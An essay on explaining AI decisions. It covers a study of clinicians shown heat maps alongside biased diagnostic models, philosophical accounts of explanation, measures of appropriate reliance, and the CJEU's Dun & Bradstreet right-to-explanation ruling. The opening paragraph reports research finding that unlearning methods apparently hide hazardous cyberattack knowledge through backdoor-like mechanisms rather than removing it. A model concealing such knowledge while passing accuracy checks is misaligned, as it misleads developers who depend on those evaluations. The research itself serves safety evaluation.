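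Shone and Dunlap also used the neurons to study unlearning methods, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Researchers commonly judge these methods by whether the model's accuracy on questions about the subject falls. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through mechanisms resembling a backdoor, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

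## Doctors shown explanations of a diagnosis

Safety researchers can judge an explanation by whether it helps them find a hidden aim in a model. For software that suggests diagnoses, the test is whether doctors make better diagnoses when it also explains its suggestions. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran such a test between April 2022 and January 2023, and published it in the medical journal JAMA later in 2023. They were mainly interested in biased models. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, regulatory guidance had suggested that explanations could reduce the harm from such models, but nobody had shown that they would.

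### Six patients and two models

The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short accounts of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, physical examination findings and chest X-rays. For each patient, they estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

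The clinicians first assessed two patients without help, and 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. They then assessed six patients with the help of AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions. The explanations were heat maps marking the regions of an X-ray that contributed most to the model's output.

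| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and the heat maps recovered little of the loss. The improvement of about two points was well within the range of chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heat maps may still help somewhat, but even a gain of seven points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

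A heat map is supposed to warn doctors when a model relies on the wrong evidence. If a model has learned to predict heart failure from signs that a patient is overweight, the map might highlight soft tissue at the edge of the X-ray, and a doctor who noticed this would have a reason to ignore the prediction. Most of the clinicians in the study can't have used the maps this way successfully. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. A heat map makes this hard for the same reason as in Buijsman's example of the highlighted shovel. A bright patch over the lower left lung might mean that the model detected fluid there, or that it reacted to the contrast of the image.

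### What a doctor needs to be able to infer

The heat maps may well have been faithful to the model. If so, someone who wants to know what goes on inside it could call them correct explanations, regardless of what the doctors did with them. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) defend a view on which the doctors' performance is the right test.

They start from the idea that an explainer conveys information so that an audience will understand, and they define understanding by the inferences it makes possible. Someone who has memorised a textbook on computers doesn't understand them if she can't work out that hers stopped because the hard disk broke. Which inferences matter depends on the purpose. A person may understand a fridge well enough to keep food fresh but not to repair it.

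Combining these ideas, Nyrup and Robinson say that a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences required for the relevant purposes. Those purposes are the ones at stake in the conversation about explainability, and they may differ from what the audience wants. If a hospital is asking whether a doctor can catch the model's errors, a reassuring picture isn't a good explanation just because she is satisfied with it.

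Nyrup and Robinson's main example is a model that predicts whether patients with severe brain injuries will regain consciousness within 12 months. Its developers, at a military hospital in Beijing, reported 88% accuracy on new patients and called the model interpretable because it was a simple linear function of nine features, such as the patient's age and the activity of known brain areas. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is interpretable for neuroscientists, who can easily compare it with earlier findings. But a physician deciding whether to use it at a hospital with different patients needs to know if the same correlations hold there. Childhood poverty, depression and antidepressants can all affect activity in one of the brain networks the model relies on, and nobody knows how much this matters after a brain injury. The model is therefore only partly explainable for her purpose, although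 she has the same information as the neuroscientists.

This example also shows that simplicity isn't enough. Nyrup and Robinson illustrate two further obstacles with an imaginary system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from the activity in certain pixels of camera footage. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, nobody can relate them to anything on the road. If the pixels show a car park in another part of the city, people know what they depict but not why it should matter. If they show the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction, people can understand the prediction and foresee that it might fail when roadworks divert the traffic.

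Heat maps on X-rays fall somewhere between these cases. A doctor who knows a great deal about lungs can name the part of the body that the map highlights, but she doesn't know which property of that region the model used, so she can't tell whether it is a sign of disease. The map therefore gives her little basis for deciding whether to accept the diagnosis for this patient. The same map could be a good explanation for an engineer who only wants to check that the model isn't reading a label in the corner of the image.

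Nyrup and Robinson judge an explanation by what it would do for an attentive audience under the right circumstances, so a defender of heat maps could question whether the study was a fair test. The clinicians may have hurried through the survey, and practice with heat maps might have made them better at spotting a suspicious one. Nyrup and Robinson count improving the audience's skills as one way to make a system explainable. But the training would need its own trial, and the study's result would still apply to clinicians who receive heat maps without it.

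### Understanding shown by successful use

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" and speak of "understandable AI". Philosophers usually require a scientific explanation to be true, and Páez argues that nobody can give a true explanation of why a deep network produced a particular output, partly because nobody can verify the values in its hidden layers. That claim about hidden layers seems wrong for networks whose weights are open to inspection, such as the one that learned to add, but his positive proposal doesn't depend on it.

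The proposal is to treat understanding as success in using what one knows. A student who answers that global warming happens "because of the increase of CO2" may only have memorised the phrase. She understands it if she can, for example, work out what would happen if emissions fell. In the same way, people show that they understand an AI system by predicting what it will do, correcting it, improving it or even gaming it. Researchers can therefore test understanding by observing what people do, without guessing how they imagine the system works.

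Páez accepts information that isn't strictly true, such as a simplified model of a complicated one, if it is "true enough" to let people do what they need to do. His example is short lists of if-then rules for estimating a patient's risk of stroke, which performed about as well as some more opaque methods. A doctor can follow the rules, and can see what would have changed the result by following a different rule.

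Páez is much less impressed by heat maps and similar methods, which he says show which features mattered but not why. He cites an experiment by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues in which such maps helped people very little to predict how an image classifier would respond to new pictures. Jabbour's clinicians had to correct a model rather than predict it, and the maps did not noticeably help with that either. But the methods Páez prefers can also fail his test. In another experiment he cites, people who saw the rules behind a system's advice got better at identifying the decisive factor, but no better at predicting the advice in new situations.

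With the standard model, clinicians who saw heat maps gained 4.4 points, compared with 2.9 for those who didn't. Even if this difference is real, the maps may only have made clinicians more willing to agree with a model that was usually right, without helping them understand it better.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

To separate these possibilities, researchers measure appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accuracy alone can't measure this. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time, and a person follows it in a fraction *p* of cases without any idea of when it is wrong. Her accuracy is

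0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*

Suppose a doctor is choosing between two diagnoses with the help of a model that is right 75% of the time, and she is as likely to follow it when it is wrong as when it is right. If an explanation leads her to follow the model 80% of the time instead of 60%, her accuracy rises from 55% to 65%, although she is no better at spotting its errors. With a model that is right only 40% of the time, the same change would lower her accuracy from 48% to 44%.

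One solution is to count four outcomes separately: following right advice, overriding right advice, following wrong advice and overriding wrong advice. Another is to ask for a decision both before and after the person sees the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe two measures that use this design:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which she switched to the right answer.
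- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which she kept her answer.

Both measures ignore cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad. Someone who always defers to the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

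Some papers use the terms differently. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found papers that claimed to measure reliance but only measured how much people's decisions changed after they saw a prediction or explanation.

Many studies also measure how much people trust the system. Raees and Papangelis warn that these ratings are weak evidence of appropriate reliance. People may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, even when both are wrong, and they may have to rely on a system they distrust.

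*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 27 people solved puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Each person answered three times: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. Accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. The explanation made people more confident but no more accurate, so anyone who had measured only confidence would have concluded that it helped.

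### Whether the result generalises

Jabbour's result is fairly typical. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people made better decisions with an AI's help, but that showing explanations along with its predictions gave no measurable further improvement. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes evidence that explanations make people less accurate when the AI is wrong.

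People often do worse with an AI than the AI would do alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found this in every earlier study it compared. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to MIT Sloan, the combination was more likely to succeed when people were better than the AI to begin with, or when the task was to create something.

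The evidence about doctors is more limited than these numbers make it seem. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and about a third of the experiments used a simulated AI. Jabbour's participants were clinicians, but they made diagnoses from case descriptions instead of seeing patients.

A language model can now write a paragraph about a case, which might tell a doctor more than a coloured patch. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

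Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the style of an explanation affects people's decisions. The 320 participants predicted from short profiles whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. All saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles measurably changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw only predictions, and the extra agreement in the explanation groups seemed to come largely from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations mainly slowed people down.

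*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers studying human–AI collaboration should focus more on how people learn. That may well be right, but Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been correct, and 20 rounds of this feedback didn't make the explanations useful.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with AI advice that was right for exactly 75% of the cars. Explanations raised their accuracy by about three percentage points. Participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain therefore came from following the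 AI more often, as in the calculation above.

Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. When these agreed, people overrode wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when the assessments were hidden. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Even the group with the most information was right only 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better by always following the AI.

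Explanations helped most in a second task that Cohen and colleagues studied, logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI answered 60% of the questions correctly. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while people who also saw explanations written by a language model scored 72.5%. The group with explanations followed the AI's right answers more often (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). Appropriate reliance should look like this, but each group had only 20 people and still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

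Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld had proposed in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions when it helps people verify the answer, which would account for such differences. A reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question, and can follow a link to see if the source supports the claim. But to verify a diagnosis of pneumonia, a doctor with a heat map has to study the X-ray and the patient much as she would without it. The proposal doesn't fit the result for the shape puzzles, where the text didn't help people even though they could have checked it against the pattern. The texts came from different language models, so their quality may have mattered too.

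If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation can help a doctor without explaining the model. The texts about the logic questions argued that an answer was correct, but did not necessarily describe how the model had reached it. A sound argument may be enough for a doctor who wants to avoid a wrong diagnosis, but an engineer who wants to remove a model's bias needs to know what produced its output.

### Comforting falsehoods

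If an explanation only has to be useful, a comforting falsehood might qualify. Nyrup and Robinson illustrate this objection with an AI system that predicts a patient will not wake from a coma. The patient's relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose were to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, an astrological explanation might serve it well, and it would be a good explanation by Nyrup and Robinson's definition.

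Nyrup and Robinson accept this conclusion but think it matters little. The relatives will almost always want a story that is also true, and astrology doesn't provide one. If someone insists that only coherence matters, a critic can object that this is paternalistic and possibly manipulative. They consider this a stronger criticism than saying that astrology never explains anything. They also leave open the possibility that a meaningful story sometimes matters more than an accurate one, for example to a dying patient.

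This reply works less well against falsehoods that serve a respectable purpose. Suppose a hospital has an accurate model and adds heat maps that highlight random parts of the lungs. Mishra and colleagues cite research showing that explanations with no useful content can increase trust. The doctors might therefore follow the model more often and make more correct diagnoses, which was the hospital's purpose.

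Measures of appropriate reliance would expose most such cases. Random maps can't help doctors tell right predictions from wrong ones, so the doctors wouldn't catch more of the model's errors. Researchers could also give one group random maps on purpose, as drug trials give one group a placebo. But a false account of the model would pass both tests if it helped doctors catch the model's errors. Someone who holds the representational view would say that the account had helped the doctors without explaining the model, and Páez would probably answer that the account was true enough.

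### A different verdict for every user and task

An explanation's usefulness also varies with the audience and the task. Text explanations helped people with logic questions but not with shape puzzles, and some research that Mishra and colleagues review suggests that novices benefit more than experts from seeing a model's intermediate reasoning.

Nyrup and Robinson compare "good explanation" to words such as "tall". Someone who is 180 centimetres is tall for a miner but short for a basketball player, and both are matters of fact once the standard is clear. Likewise, once a hospital specifies who will use a heat map and for what, a trial can show whether it helps.

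This makes the standard objective, but meeting it takes a lot of testing. A regulator can't approve heat maps in general, and a trial with lung specialists is little evidence of how nurses would do. A result may not hold even for the same people after a model update. If an explanation works mainly by making people agree with the AI, it helps only while the AI is more accurate than they are. Medicine already accepts similar limits with drugs, which regulators approve for particular conditions and groups of patients.

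### Accuracy in place of explanation

The last objection is that patients would benefit more from proven accuracy than from any explanation. Alex John London opposes blanket requirements for explainability because they would push hospitals towards simpler, less accurate models, and more patients would fall ill or die as a result. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque algorithm if they have good evidence that it is reliable.

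Jabbour's results give this argument some support. Without heat maps, the clinicians were 14.2 points more accurate with the standard model than with the biased one. Adding heat maps changed their accuracy by only about two points with either model. A hospital with a limited budget would probably help its patients more by testing its models for bias than by adding heat maps.

One reply to London is that hospitals may not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. The stroke rules that Páez described were about as accurate as some opaque methods, and Nyrup and Robinson note that researchers increasingly doubt that the trade-off is inherent. This weakens London's argument where a simple model does as well as an opaque one, but not where the opaque one is clearly better.

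A more serious difficulty is that accuracy is always measured on a particular group of patients. The model for brain injuries did well at a second hospital in Guangzhou, but that result doesn't show how it would do among patients who differ in age, income or medication. Its overall accuracy could even stay the same while it failed a particular group. Defenders of the accuracy argument can answer that the hospital should test the model on its own patients, including the groups most at risk. Such a test would provide better evidence than any explanation now available, but it takes time, and meanwhile patients go without whatever benefit the model offers.

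A doctor also can't work out from accuracy figures how to combine a prediction with other evidence. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme that is also associated with recovery from brain injury. With illustrative numbers, suppose a patient initially has an even chance of recovery. A positive prediction is four times as common among patients who recover as among those who don't, and a positive blood test is three times as common. If the two results are independent among patients with the same outcome, the odds of recovery after two positives are 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, or 92%. If the enzyme comes from the same brain activity that the model measures, the test may add nothing, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. The doctor could know exactly how accurate the model and the test are and still not know which figure to use. Researchers could measure the overlap for one test, but not for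 every combination of tests a doctor might order. Knowing what the model responds to, and what causes that, would help her judge how much the results overlap.

In practice, doctors often ask for something closer to what London has in mind. Nyrup and Robinson describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that Mark Sendak and colleagues built and introduced in a hospital. The clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had tested it and which decisions it was meant to support. They weren't interested in using it to interpret what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause. Two specially trained nurses monitored the model's output and translated it into actions for the doctors. A patient may still be entitled to reasons that her doctor doesn't need.

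## A refused phone contract and the reasons owed to the customer

Unlike a doctor, who can overrule a model's diagnosis, a customer refused a contract because of an automated score can only ask for reasons and try to get the decision changed. European law gives her some help with both, and a leading case on how much help concerns a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

An Austrian phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, identified in the court papers only as CK, because her finances were too weak according to an automated assessment. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating specialist, had made the assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it didn't have to tell her any more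 because the rest was a trade secret.

The company had told CK very little. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's later judgment in the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". That phrase doesn't show whether a given fact raised or lowered her score, or how high the score had to be.

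In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found the information inadequate. The decision became final and the company disclosed nothing new, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went back to court, where the judges noticed that the information she had received, including the score, showed that she had very good credit. Yet the operator had refused her because she might not be able to pay €10 a month. The score the company had explained to CK seemed to be different from the one the operator had used.

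### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Its preamble mentions "an explanation of the decision", and lawyers had long debated whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. The Viennese court asked the CJEU what CK was entitled to. On 27 February 2025, the CJEU answered that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result.

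The CJEU first compared the GDPR's official translations. The French, Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to important information. The English "meaningful" and its German counterpart can mean either that people can understand the information or that it has some value. The court treated all these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the right to this information. A person may contest a fully automated decision about her, but she can't do so effectively unless she understands the reasons for it.

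The company must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the company can't use the complexity of the process as an excuse. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

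The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, while the demand for intelligibility comes from the usefulness framing. The company must explain one result about one person to that person. The explanation is right if it describes the real procedure and she can use it to respond. A mismatch like CK's is good evidence that the explanation is wrong. The CJEU held that if the operator acted on a different profile, she can demand to see it, and that the company must explain how it arrived at that profile and why it differs from the "equal weighting" result.

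The Viennese court also worried that a company could give a false explanation. Its expert had proposed giving CK the data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex, along with the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU didn't adopt this list. It confirmed that people may check whether the data about them are correct, but gave CK no comparable way to check that the company had described its procedure truthfully. Data protection authorities may have to do this checking, since they can demand any information they need for their work.

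A company that claims a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled out such blanket exclusions. The CJEU only interprets the law, as its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) points out, and it left the Viennese court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell CK.

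### A score with three parts

An invented example shows how much depends on the kind of explanation a company chooses. Suppose it scores applicants for a phone contract like this:

score = 2 × income − 10 × missed payments − 4 × recent moves

Income is in hundreds of euros a month, and applicants need at least 30 points. One applicant earns €2,200, has missed one payment and has moved twice recently. Her score is 44 − 10 − 8 = 26, so the company refuses her.

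Feature attribution divides the credit or blame for a result among the inputs. To do this it needs something to compare her with. Suppose the company uses a typical applicant:

| | Income | Missed payments | Recent moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 22 | 1 | 2 | 26 |
| Typical applicant | 25 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| Contribution to the difference | −6 | −10 | −4 | −20 |

The missed payment accounts for half the difference, but it was not the only factor that could have changed the result. The applicant was 4 points short of the 30 she needed to pass. Without the missed payment she would have scored 36, and either another €200 a month or one fewer move would have brought her to exactly 30.

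The attribution is arithmetically correct, but it explains why she scored 20 points less than a typical applicant, not why the company refused her. It also leaves out the pass mark, so she can't tell what would have been enough.

The choice of comparison also matters. Suppose the company compares her with someone who earns €2,000, has missed one payment, hasn't moved, and passes with exactly 30. Her income now counts in her favour, contributing +4, while her moves contribute −8 and the missed payment, which had looked decisive, contributes 0. A company could draw attention away from an awkward factor just by choosing a suitable comparison.

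Attribution is harder to calculate for more complicated models. The widely used Shapley method changes the inputs one at a time from the comparison's values to the applicant's, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. The order makes no difference in a formula that only adds and subtracts, but it does in a model where, say, missed payments matter less if the applicant has a high income. The resulting number then no longer describes what would happen if one particular input changed. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) cites a study by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people tried to infer how a model worked in general from several such explanations, and typically got it wrong.

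A counterfactual explanation for the applicant would be "You would have passed with €200 more a month." This takes account of the pass mark and gives her something to aim for, but it omits the missed payment, which took more points off her score than her moves did. It also assumes that nothing else changes. Suppose she finds a job that pays €200 more and moves house to take it. Her new score is 48 − 10 − 12 = 26, and the company refuses her again. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a similar objection from Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, who argue that companies should recommend actions and account for their side effects, rather than treat each input as if it could change independently.

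### One altered case or a general rule

In 2017, Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. As Buijsman presents the format, a company states the values that led to the score, then gives different values for some variables and the score that would have resulted if everything else had stayed the same. A program usually finds the alternative values by searching for the smallest change to the application that would reverse the decision.

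The approach appeals to companies and customers because it takes little computation and doesn't require anyone to look inside the model. Laypeople can easily understand the result, since children learn sometime between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how the past could have gone differently. But there is no neutral way to decide which change is smallest. In the example, removing one move halves the applicant's total, while €200 is only 9% of her income, so the income change is smaller in percentage terms. If the program instead uses the formula's units, which are single moves and hundreds of euros, the change in moves is smaller, at one unit rather than two.

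Buijsman argues that a counterfactual explains a result only insofar as it suggests a general rule. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. If we learn that a slower ball wouldn't have broken it, we naturally infer that balls above a certain speed break glass. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been much more massive, because the ball would have hit the ground first. But someone who doesn't know the law of gravity would learn almost nothing from this. Restricting explanations to small changes doesn't solve the problem. One image classifier mistook a dragonfly on a yellow shovel for a banana, but got it right when the shovel was red or blue. The change of colour is small, yet the counterfactual leaves people puzzled about what the classifier is doing.

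He therefore turns to Woodward's account of explanation, which requires a general rule and which he calls the manipulationist definition. Let *b* be the model and *x*₁ the applicant's data. An explanation of her result is a rule *G* that meets two conditions:

- *G*(*x*₁) is equal to *b*(*x*₁), within a margin of error chosen in advance.
- For at least one other input *x*₂, *G*(*x*₂) is equal to *b*(*x*₂) within the same margin, and *b*(*x*₂) differs from *b*(*x*₁).

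A rule gives a deeper explanation if it covers more cases, is more accurate or uses more abstract variables. The rule describes the model rather than the world, so if a program calculates a flagpole's height from its shadow, the shadow does explain the program's output.

In the invented example, the company can state its rule exactly in one sentence: applicants need €1,500 a month, plus €500 for each missed payment and €200 for each recent move. The applicant could have worked out from this that moving house for the new job would cancel the benefit of her raise. The sentence is also concise and intelligible, as the CJEU requires. A model with hundreds of inputs that affect each other won't have such a simple summary. The company could still offer a rule that is roughly right for people like her, but it might mislead her if her circumstances changed much.

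Buijsman also cites experimental evidence from Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, who showed people two counterfactual cases for each piece of advice a system gave. These people were no better at identifying the decisive factor or predicting the system's advice than people who received no explanation. This supports Buijsman's claim that counterfactual cases alone teach people little about how a system works. The test may be too demanding for a customer who only wants a phone contract, since she doesn't need to predict what the system would do with anyone else's application.

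### Changing the next decision or overturning the last one

What the customer needs depends on what she is trying to do. Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes that an explanation of an automated decision can serve:

- *Justification* concerns whether a company should be using the model at all. This depends on its reliability, its fairness and the legitimacy of its use across everyone it affects. Experts have to produce the evidence, and the public is entitled to know that they have done so.
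- *Recourse* helps a person get a better decision next time. It takes for granted that the model worked properly, and offers her advice such as earning €200 more.
- *Contestability* means giving a person information she can use as a basis for demanding that a past decision be revoked. She suspects a mistake, and the company may prefer that she doesn't find it.

Huang and Grote only require the information to show a serious possibility that the decision was wrong, enough for someone to review the case. They say "information" rather than "explanation" because a simple fact, such as the model's uncertainty, might be enough. By this standard, CK already had grounds for a review without a counterfactual, because the operator had refused her even though her disclosed score was good.

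Wachter and colleagues hoped counterfactuals would help people contest decisions and improve their chances next time. Huang and Grote examine three kinds of mistake and are more pessimistic.

The simplest case is an error in the data or the calculation. Suppose the company's records count one of the applicant's moves twice. She can spot the error at once if the company tells her that she would have passed with one move instead of two, but not if it tells her that she needed €200 more. The company doesn't know that its record is wrong, so she gets the helpful counterfactual only by luck. It would be easier and more reliable to show her the record and ask whether it is correct, which people can already demand under the GDPR.

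Counterfactuals are more useful in discrimination cases. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who scored badly on personality tests that employers used to screen candidates for low-skilled service jobs. A discrimination claim needed the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with a better test result, along with evidence that his disorder explained the result and didn't affect his ability to do the work. The counterfactual "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might be enough on its own to support a claim.

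But many counterfactuals are true of any one decision. A company could truthfully tell Behm that more work experience would also have got him an interview, and he would never learn about the tests. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem. Companies can exploit it by choosing the counterfactual that embarrasses them least, which Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking. Programming the system to report the smallest change that would reverse the decision doesn't protect applicants either, because a prohibited factor may have affected the decision even if changing that factor isn't the smallest such change. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual involving a prohibited factor, however large the change. A single well-chosen statement isn't enough, because useful advice for next time concerns things people can change, and the law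 mostly prohibits decisions based on things they can't.

Changing one fact at a time can miss discrimination, even if every fact is tested. Suppose a formula adds 2 points for being white and 2 for being a man, and a woman who isn't white ends up 4 points short. Changing either fact alone would leave her 2 points short, but changing both would let her pass. To rule this out, someone has to test every combination of prohibited factors. Three yes-or-no factors have seven combinations, and ten have 1,023. Even these tests would not detect discrimination by a model that had no information about race but used postcodes that closely track it.

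The third kind of mistake occurs when a generally accurate model is wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that his risk would have been low if he weren't vegan. That explanation is reasonable for most people, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to challenge the prediction, but only if he knows enough medicine to see why it may not apply to him.

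### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model with a limited number of their own questions. Behm could ask what would have happened if he had done better on the test or belonged to a different race, without waiting for the employer to volunteer the answer. A case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge could help him choose his questions, much as a doctor asks about things a patient wouldn't think to mention.

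The number of questions has to be limited partly because the answers can reveal the model. In the invented example, an applicant who saw her new score after each change could work out the company's formula with three questions, one for each factor, if she knew that it only added and subtracted. Real models are much harder to reconstruct, but researchers have shown that it can be done, and that answers can also reveal sensitive information. However, a limit may prevent her from asking the question that would have exposed a mistake. A similar conflict arose over trade secrets in CK's case, and the CJEU's solution of letting an authority see what the customer can't would work here too.

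The proposal is also expensive. An hour of a case worker's time could easily cost more than several months of CK's phone contract, though it would be a small expense compared with a mortgage or a job. Critics of the right to explanation add that people who learn how a model works can game it, and that those who are already well off are usually better placed to do so. They also object that institutions don't have to explain ordinary human decisions in such detail. Huang and Grote concede that these burdens are real and leave open how much is too much. They reply that the alternatives, such as having independent institutions certify models as safe, give the individual no part in challenging a decision about her. For simple mistakes in the data, letting her check the record would achieve most of the benefit for much less money.

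### Whether the reasons must be the model's causes

The explanations so far all correctly state how the model's output depends on its input, so they are true of the model in at least one sense. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that people often need nothing deeper to judge whether a decision was justified. In many cases, an explanation that cites something like beliefs and desires is enough if it lets people track how the system behaves, even if it isn't faithful to how the system computes its answer.

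His argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that we can predict what something will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. The last method works well for a chess computer. If we assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, we can rank its 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect it to choose one near the top. After it moves, we can use the same beliefs and goals to judge whether the move was good.

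Officials and companies already explain human decisions by giving reasons. If a judge gives a lenient sentence because she believes the offender is remorseful, nobody asks what happened in her brain. Zerilli classes both humans and deep networks as systems whose workings nobody can follow step by step. Requiring faithful accounts of the computation would therefore hold machines to a standard that people don't meet.

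For the invented applicant, such an explanation might be that the company wants customers who pay, and that its system treats people with her income, missed payment and moves as unlikely to pay. This leaves out the arithmetic, but it would be wrong if improving those three factors didn't raise her score. Dun & Bradstreet's account of CK's score fails even this easy test, because anyone who relied on it would have expected the operator to accept CK.

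In practice, the CJEU's standard may be close to Zerilli's, though its phrase "actually applied" sounds stricter. The judges didn't require disclosure of the algorithm, and they suggested that it could be enough to describe how changes in the data affect the result, which is a fact about the system's behaviour.

Counterfactuals would not reveal the "principles actually applied" if two models behaved identically for different reasons. Suppose one model deducts 4 points for each recent move. Another uses the number of moves to estimate how likely the applicant is to be an immigrant, and deducts points for that, which also works out at 4 points per move. Every applicant gets the same score from both models, so every counterfactual about her data is the same too. But the applicant would have a much stronger complaint about the second model, and the "principles actually applied" would plausibly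 include its estimate of whether she is an immigrant. No number of questions about her own application would uncover that estimate. Someone would have to look inside the model, perhaps with a probe, or ask the developers what they had designed it to do.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a separate right to explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems for assessing credit. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

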